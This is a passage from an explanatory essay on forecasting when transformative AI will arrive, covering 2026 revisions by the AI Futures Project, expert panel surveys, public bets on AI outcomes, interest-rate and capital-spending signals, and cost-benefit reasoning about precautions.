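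If transformative AI had not arrived by 2035, that would count more heavily against the model if growth had not slowed. If growth slowed as she expected, non-arrival has a 40% chance under the model, and her credence in the model falls to 64%. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, non-arrival has only a 2.3% chance, and her credence falls to 9%. Anyone defending the model in 2035 would need to show from the record of spending, chips and methods that growth had slowed. Otherwise, they could go on blaming a slowdown indefinitely whenever the forecast failed.

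The median also moves later as time passes without transformative AI. At the end of 2026, her median is the start of 2036, nine years away. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 and she keeps the same assumptions, her median will be late 2038, still eight years away. This follows from ordinary updating on a distribution with a long tail. A median that moves later is suspicious only if it moves faster than the forecaster's own earlier probabilities imply.

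### Three forecasters, one model

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland and two colleagues used one model with different settings, then adjusted its output by judgement. They gave these dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
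| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts' 10th percentiles are within five months of one another and their medians within about two years, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Much of that difference comes from how much each forecaster trusts the model.

Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output. He became slightly more confident because different ways of setting the compute requirement gave similar answers, and he moved his date one month earlier because events had been following *AI 2027* at about three quarters of its pace. Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too high, and he cut them to 60% and 80%. Giving the model 85 to 90% credence, and assuming a 1% yearly chance if the model is wrong, would have produced almost the same numbers.

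Lifland made his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. He had done the same in April 2025, when an earlier model put a similar milestone at December 2028 and he gave a median of 2030. By August 2026 he thought that adjustment had been right, but he made a smaller one this time because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

Lifland and colleagues explain that all three forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts leave out the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow it down. Someone who wants to know when the Automated Coder will actually exist has to include that chance, which extends the range at its late end.

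In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a similarly wide range, with a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He attributes most of the range before 2045 to specific possibilities, such as AI research speeding itself up or a shortage of compute from about 2028, and the years after 2045 mainly to "residual uncertainty" that he is fundamentally wrong about everything. He forecasts the adoption of such AI separately, giving a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to be doing half of knowledge work and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. A range for the economic transformation that Cotra's definition requires would have to include that delay.

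### A year and a half of revisions

The group's dates have moved several times since it published *AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | AGI (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
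| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the new model that December, attributes much of the three-to-five-year delay in the forecast dates to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Events had little to do with the delay. Its size is a rough measure of how much a forecast can depend on modelling choices, and a range calculated from either version alone would not account for this dependence.

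The April 2026 revision relied on both evidence and judgement. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because METR had revised its measurements and new models were continuing the fast trend. He also lowered the time horizon at 80% success that an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, cutting the target to a third brings the date forward by about six months. He gave some weight to company researchers who kept predicting even earlier dates, though he noted that many other researchers expected later ones.

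Some apparent shifts in forecasts do not reflect a change in anyone's opinion. According to Longterm Wiki, the default settings in the public version of the model were changed from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion, and the group described the changes in its members' medians as gradual. Opinions can also be vague. A forecaster commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update wrote that his views were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he found that he was close to Lifland and said his views were evidently not very stable on reflection.

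### The November surprise

In November 2026 the group changed its forecasts much more sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every author now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone, which is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, is the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

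The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly METR's twofold rate divided by the 1.2-fold rate METR would expect without AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

They then estimated the new date in several ways.

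| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in choosing research directions continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid 2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation follows its trend | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up gained with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
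| The AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and is the least secure. It uses the August model with its existing settings but keeps only the simulated futures that show the 1.7-fold speed-up. This is a correct way to update if the model is sound, but the forecast then depends on simulations that were very unlikely under the model. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the date later, because AI's contribution would then have been growing more slowly.

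The alternative is to trust the model less. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model in August, and thought so large a speed-up had a 20% chance if the model was wrong, compared with 4% if it was right. Odds of 4 to 1 in the model's favour become 4 × 4/20, or 0.8 to 1, and their confidence falls to 44%. Three months of surprising evidence would thus lower confidence in this model far more than four years without transformative AI would lower confidence in the one in the worked example. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong, but their preliminary analysis reached no strong conclusion.

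The surprise also went in the opposite direction to Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments, which had made their dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. Adjusting that way is natural when the model's date is early, since there is more room for error on the late side, but a model can also leave out something that speeds up progress.

How far the dates should move depends heavily on how fast progress is. In the worked example, growth 1.4 times as fast until the end of 2030 raises the chance of arrival by then from 31% to 62%, and growth twice as fast raises it to 93%. METR's figure for Anthropic is uncertain, and its estimate for all developers together was only 1.4. Someone who gives equal weight to the old pace, 1.4 times that pace and twice that pace gets a 62% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, which is a large update but leaves more than a one-in-three chance of a later date.

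Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought the forecast had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

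### What frequent revisions say about confidence

Mowshowitz also complained that many people were updating in November when they should have done so months earlier. If he is right, their earlier forecasts were poor, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, but this is only weak evidence of such a lag. Three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and the revision before them had gone the other way.

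The size of the revisions is more informative. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she gives an event a 10% chance, she should therefore expect at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising it to 50%, since that alone would bring the average to 10% even if her probability fell to zero in every other case. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027. In November he thought a harder milestone more likely than not by the end of that year. A well-calibrated forecaster makes revisions like this only occasionally, so one who makes them every few months has been stating ranges that are too narrow.

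Kokotajlo's range is the easiest to question on these grounds. In August he put 80% of his probability within three and a quarter years, although his median for the same milestone had moved by about two years since January. Part of that movement came from new evidence, which should narrow a range as well as shift it. But some came from changing his mind about the target, which he could do again.

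More data does not always narrow the range. In a reply to a reader, apparently by one of the authors, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that the range may widen if the event seems to be getting further away, because compute and research staff grow more slowly in later years. In the worked example, if the model is right and the event has not happened by the end of 2030, the 80% range shrinks only from about 13 years to 12.

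### When agreement counts as evidence

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of setting the compute requirement gave the same date "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he had not simply tuned them to match, though the authors admit they may have been biased without knowing it. But statistical independence also requires that an error in one method not make the others more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

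If n methods each have a typical error of s years, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the typical error of their average is

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If three methods each have a typical error of two years and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1.2 years. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, that figure rises to 1.9 years, which is hardly better than using one method. The August methods had so much in common that a high correlation is a reasonable guess, and by November all three were found to have missed the same acceleration.

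The five November methods share a weakness, because most of them use Anthropic's staff surveys, its figures on automation or METR's estimate of the company's progress. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or METR's figure is nearer to 1.3 than to 2, several of the methods will be wrong together. Evidence from other sources is therefore more useful, even when it disagrees. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* relies on OpenAI's and Google's records of what their agents complete and uses little or no data from Anthropic. His comparison also has problems, but they are different from those of the November methods.

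Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues say that this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. But ChatGPT came out between those surveys, and survey respondents, traders and modellers all saw it. Their common movement shows that a wide range of people thought the news important, not that three methods independently found AI to be close. Sarma and colleagues also report that changing the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, which is about as much as the median for high-level machine intelligence moved between the two surveys.

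### What expert panels add

If methods built on recent trends share the same errors, a panel of people who reason in other ways should be a useful check. In the April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Scott Alexander had written in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the current discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so roughly half the experts gave dates later than the range he described.

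The panel was forecasting a much harder milestone than the Automated Coder. To count as AGI under the panel's definition, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also has to be commercially available, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. A company could automate its coding and much of its research years before any system met all these conditions.

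The dates are also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the median answers gives only a rough idea of what one expert would say, but it shows how much the condition matters.

| By | Experts' probability if it happens before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

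Without the condition, the median is therefore in the late 2050s.

Even this range understates the panel's uncertainty, because it is the range of a typical expert. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same panel, found that across all questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the two halves are variances, the combined distribution has a standard deviation √2 times that of a typical expert, so a reader with no reason to prefer one expert over another should use a range about 40% wider. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each year gives this wider range. Averaging their dates would combine confident forecasts of 2030 and 2050 into 2040, a year that neither expert thinks likely.

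The choice of average also affects how cautious the panel looks. The experts' median date for a 20% chance of AGI was 2039. On a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, they gave a mean chance of 35% that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. The second figure may be higher partly because a few experts with high estimates can pull up a mean, and partly because a technology could perhaps matter that much without passing the panel's strict test for AGI.

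The panel's short-term answers are a reason to discount its long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute told participants that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours around 2030. That takes 2.4 doublings, so the forecast implies at least a year and a half per doubling. At METR's slow long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

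Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. This happened in 2026. Experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters had predicted even slower progress, as Todd also found for other forecasts. The superforecasters' record is therefore no reason to prefer their dates to the experts'.

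The panel's long-run dates still deserve some weight, because they depend on more than the pace of test scores. An expert who misjudges when AI will complete an eight-hour programming task could still be right that AI will need decades longer to outperform good professionals in every office occupation. The experts' average rating of AI's importance in 2040 also rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale in the nine months between the two surveys. Both surveys predate METR's study, so they do not yet show how the panel reacted to it.

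## How can one bet on a date, and act on the odds?

A person's credence sets the odds at which she should be willing to bet. The forecaster in the last section's example ended with a 25% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, so she thinks non-arrival is three times as likely as arrival. She should stake $1 on arrival if she can win more than $3, and take the other side if the prize is smaller. Anyone who exaggerates a forecast can expect to lose money on bets like this, but such bets work badly for transformative AI. Some of the reasons also make it hard to infer a date from financial markets.

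### Rewarding honest probabilities

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty based on the probability she stated and what then happened. A common one, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and squares it. If she believes 25%, her expected penalty is

Stating 25%: 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Stating 10%: 0.25 × 0.90² + 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.2100

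Any misstatement adds the square of its distance from her real belief, here 0.15², to her expected penalty, so she does best by stating what she believes. If the penalty were the difference itself, not its square, she would expect 0.375 for stating 25% and only 0.25 for stating 0%, so she would do better to deny that arrival was possible. The loss that developers use to train language models also rewards honest probabilities.

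Such scores can separate skill from luck only over many forecasts, and transformative AI can arrive just once. If it has not arrived by 2031, someone who gave it a 25% chance of arriving by then and someone who gave it 5% will both look reasonable.

### Money that matters less to the winner

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The odds are 4 to 1, which implies a probability of 20%. Someone who thinks such growth is more likely than that should expect to gain by joining MacAskill's side, and someone who thinks it is less likely should expect to gain by joining Moll's.

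That is true only if a dollar is worth the same to the winner in either case. Most people would be richer after such growth, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. If it mattered half as much, someone on MacAskill's side would need a credence of 33% to break even, because each $4 won would feel like $2. If AI had killed everyone, no odds would be good enough. So the 20% is a rough guide to what either side believes.

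The agreement also has no escrow, so both sides rely on the losers to pay out of concern for their reputations. Ho alone could owe $200,000.

To decide who has won, the parties agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession would not count. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. A neutral arbiter will settle any remaining dispute.

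Holden Karnofsky and the economist Bryan Caplan dealt with the same difficulty by letting Caplan judge the outcome of their bet. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so he breaks even in expectation if he gives himself a one-in-six chance of winning. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, far less than Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space.

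### Payment in advance

The usual remedy for money that loses its value is to pay the person who expects arrival first. Suppose the forecaster receives $100 at the end of 2026 and repays an agreed sum at the end of 2030 only if transformative AI has not arrived. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $121.55 in four years. She expects to repay with a probability of 75%, so her break-even repayment is

121.55 / 0.75 ≈ $162

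A sceptic who gives arrival a 5% chance needs a repayment of at least $128 (121.55 / 0.95). Any repayment between $128 and $162 therefore looks good to both sides. If the sceptic also sees a 10% chance that the borrower will fail to repay, his minimum rises to $142.

This arrangement gives her the money while she can still use it, but the $162 repayment assumes that she values money equally whether or not AI arrives. If she expects money to be worthless after AI arrives, she wouldn't mind owing a bank then, so an ordinary loan is as good for her as the bet. Repaying $162 amounts to 12.8% interest a year, and she should refuse the bet if she can borrow for less. Payment in advance therefore works best for people who can't borrow at a lower rate or who expect to keep using money after AI arrives.

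The best-known bet of this kind is about extinction. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan explains that he paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Doubling in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan regards the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have earned 2% a year after inflation, he had to think doom at least 35% likely to break even. But Yudkowsky also wrote into the terms that he hoped to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to keep the world going, so his taking the bet is poor evidence of how likely he thought doom was.

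No one else took the same bet for nine years, until Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had paid Greg Colbourn $250, to be repaid as an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date in 2030. At a real interest rate of 2%, Colbourn needs a credence of about 46% that the world will end by then to break even, because he has less than four years before he must pay back double. Colbourn had already accepted a larger wager, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, in which his opponent bet 10,000 euros that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027.

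Caplan adds that people who expect doom would borrow heavily if they took their own view seriously, and that he has never met one who claimed to. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts the chance at 25% would still have a 75% chance of having to repay the debt, and may care more about preventing doom than about spending before it. All three extinction bets remain open. They provide little information about arrival dates, since someone who expects transformative AI in 2029 and expects it to go well should take Caplan's side.

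### A bet on measurable milestones

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later devised Epoch AI's Direct Approach, tried to avoid these problems by betting on events well short of transformation. In April 2022 a forum post had put the chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous abilities at more than 30%. In reply, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events:

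- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- more than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run of more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed
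- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one of these would happen by January 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their own favour that at most one would happen by January 2030. Tomás B. accepted the earlier date, staking $500 to win $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the later one, staking $1,500 to win $500. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the earlier deadline.

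Barnett has since harshly criticized his own bet. When he finally looked through MATH, he judged that about 80% of the problems needed little more than routine calculation. The low score that had made the test look hard came from a small, old model. The existing trend in training compute was already enough to bring about the fifth event. The dishwashing robot was the only event he still considered a good choice.

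The bet's structure also favoured the other side. If seven independent events each have a 25% chance, the chance that at least two happen is 56%. These events were not independent, since progress in language models drove several of them. Still, few people would have guessed from the list that a 25% chance for each was enough to make an even bet unfavourable.

Losing the bet also did not commit Barnett to an early date. After conceding, he moved his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He kept it that late because he saw a large gap between benchmark scores and economic change. Critics had pointed out that the original post claimed a probability of just over 30%, and that a person could hold that view and still decline an even bet on related events. Using milestones made the bet easy to settle but separated it from the disagreement that had prompted it.

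### What interest rates can reveal

Investors place much larger bets every day, and some economists have tried to infer a forecast of transformative AI from market prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that people who expect transformative AI should save less, because saving is of little use to them if they expect to be far richer and of no use if they expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract lenders.

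A simple model shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose that doubling people's consumption halves the value they place on an extra dollar, and ignore impatience. Today's value of a dollar delivered in ten years is then the probability-weighted average of 1 / (the factor by which consumption grows). Consumption ordinarily grows 1.2-fold in a decade. If there is a 25% chance that it grows fivefold instead, the dollar is worth 0.75 / 1.2 + 0.25 / 5, or 67.5 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of 4.0% a year.

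| Expectation for the next ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1.8% |
| 10% chance of fivefold growth | 2.6% |
| 25% chance of fivefold growth | 4.0% |
| 25% chance of extinction | 4.8% |
| Certain fivefold growth | 17.5% |

Near-certainty would be unmistakable. A chance of 10% would move the rate by less than a point, which many other things can also do.

Chow and colleagues support the link with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real interest rates preceded faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They think share prices are a worse guide because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates reduce the present value of those profits, as does the risk of extinction. In the forum post that preceded the paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded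 that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The argument for higher rates depends on an extra dollar being worth less to people once they are richer. But if growth brings treatments and services that no one can buy today, people may want to save for them. Uncertainty also works against the predicted rise in rates, since people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more. And the people who become rich from AI may be the ones who save most.

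An investor who expects transformative AI sooner than others do can bet on higher interest rates by selling long-term bonds short. She can profit before the AI arrives, as soon as other investors change their minds. If the 30-year real rate rises from 2% to 3%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses a quarter of its value. But she would profit equally if rates rose for some other reason.

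Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of the neutral real rate, the level that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, are about one percentage point higher than in 2020. In the model above, a one-point rise corresponds to a 12% chance of fivefold growth. However, four estimates of the neutral rate fell by a cumulative 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI announcements. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

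*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) also found that yields fell around AI news. It studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

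In the simplest model, this means that investors came to expect less growth or to fear catastrophe less. That is an odd response to faster progress, and Andrews and Farboodi list other possibilities, such as gains that go to wealthy savers or better government finances that make government bonds safer. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but if economists cannot agree whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields, nobody can use yields to infer when transformative AI will arrive.

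The rise continued in 2026. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported in August that 30-year US real yields were near 3%, close to an 18-year high. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had already sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and governments were also borrowing heavily. In October, ten-year yields fell by about 0.17 percentage points after concerns about AI companies pushed the Nasdaq 100 share index down 5.5% in a week, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). Both movements fit the theory of Chow and colleagues, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for loans.

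### What spending on data centres can reveal

AI companies' capital spending looks like a bet that AGI will arrive. *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, an investor's essay, argues that only AGI can explain the strategy of companies such as Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, and imagines inferring a probability of AGI from their total spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at $155 billion in 2022, $381 billion in 2025 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. It estimates $1.09 trillion for 2027.

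Such spending can pay off without transformative AI. Suppose companies invest $1 trillion in equipment that lasts five years and want a return of 10% a year. They need to earn about $264 billion a year after running costs. If they invest $1 trillion every year, the income they need levels off at $1.3 trillion a year once five years' worth of equipment is in use. That is many times what AI companies earn now, but only a little over 1% of world output. AI that was merely very useful to programmers, advertisers and office workers might earn that much.

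Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result with a full model. Assuming that companies expect at least to break even, they calculate that a 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity would justify the spending estimated for 2027. That rise would add about five percentage points to US output by 2030, spread over several years. Their more dramatic scenarios, in which output rises by up to 58 points, require further jumps in productivity. They justify considering those jumps with industry forecasts and past technologies rather than the 2027 spending.

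Companies may also invest without expecting a good return. *AI Capex Arms Race* argues that fear of competitors keeps them spending, and cites a projection that Alphabet's free cash flow would fall by roughly 90% in 2026. A company might reasonably accept a poor return on data centres to avoid losing its existing business to a rival. The essay also points out that the first investors in useful infrastructure can still lose heavily. Investors could therefore be ruined even if transformative AI arrives, or make a profit without it.

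### When a precaution is worth its cost

Someone deciding what to do about an uncertain date doesn't need to know whether arrival is likely. The basic rule is to take a precaution if

Probability × loss avoided > cost

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on protecting hospitals and power grids from attacks by much more capable AI. Officials estimate that if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, there is a 20% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage, and they expect the protection to prevent half the damage. If transformative AI does arrive by then, the protection would prevent an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × $200 billion, or $20 billion. With a 25% chance of arrival, the expected benefit is $5 billion, five times the cost, even though the officials think arrival by that date is unlikely.

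The precaution breaks even at a credence of 1/20, or 5%, so a sceptic at 10% and an enthusiast at 60% should both support it. Their disagreement about dates would matter if the precaution cost $8 billion, because the break-even credence would then be 40%.

The benefit depends on the probability of arrival, the probability of an attack and how well the protection works, so multiplying 25% by the full $200 billion would overstate it tenfold. But the rule gives a dollar lost in a disaster the same weight as any other dollar. People pay more for fire insurance than its expected value because losing a house would hurt them more than the premiums do. The same reasoning justifies spending somewhat more on precautions against losses that a country could not recover from.

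Waiting for better evidence can be expensive if preparation takes time. Suppose the protection takes three years to install. It would be ready for an arrival in 2030 if work started at the end of 2026, but not if work started a year later. The forecaster puts the chance of arrival during 2030 at about 12%, so the expected cost of the delay is 0.12 × $20 billion, or $2.4 billion. Another year's evidence could save at most the $1 billion that the protection costs, even if it were certain to show whether the protection was needed.

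### Plans for early and late dates

The choice is often between preparing for an early date and preparing for a late one. Suppose a foundation can fund quick projects, which produce results before 2031, or the training of researchers, who take years to become productive. The table gives the value of each plan in arbitrary units. The foundation gets more than half the benefit from half the money because it funds the best projects of each kind first.

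| Plan | Value if arrival is by 2030 | Value if it is later | Average at 10% credence | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick projects only | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Training only | 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Half of each | 7 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

The mixed plan is best at any credence between 22% and 67%. Some forecasters' probabilities moved by about the width of that range within three months in 2026, and a foundation that followed their forecasts with a mixed plan would not have had to start again. The mixed plan loses this advantage where partial efforts achieve little, as when a power line is only half built.

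Early dates may deserve more weight than their probability alone would justify, because if transformative AI arrives late, other people will have years to do the same work. But acting on an early date can do harm if the date proves wrong. A 35-year-old who stops saving $10,000 a year from 2027 to 2030 will have about $43,000 less at the end of 2030, at 5% interest, and $153,000 less by the end of 2056. A student who leaves university may find it hard to return. An organisation that warns the public of arrival in 2027 may lose its audience for a later warning, even if its own forecasters thought 2027 unlikely. It can reduce that risk by publishing the probability along with the date.

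These losses should be counted too. At a 25% credence in arrival by 2030, a choice that helps only if arrival is early is worth making only if the benefit in that case is at least three times the loss if arrival is late. Moving some savings into accounts that allow early withdrawal easily meets that condition, but spending all of one's savings probably doesn't.
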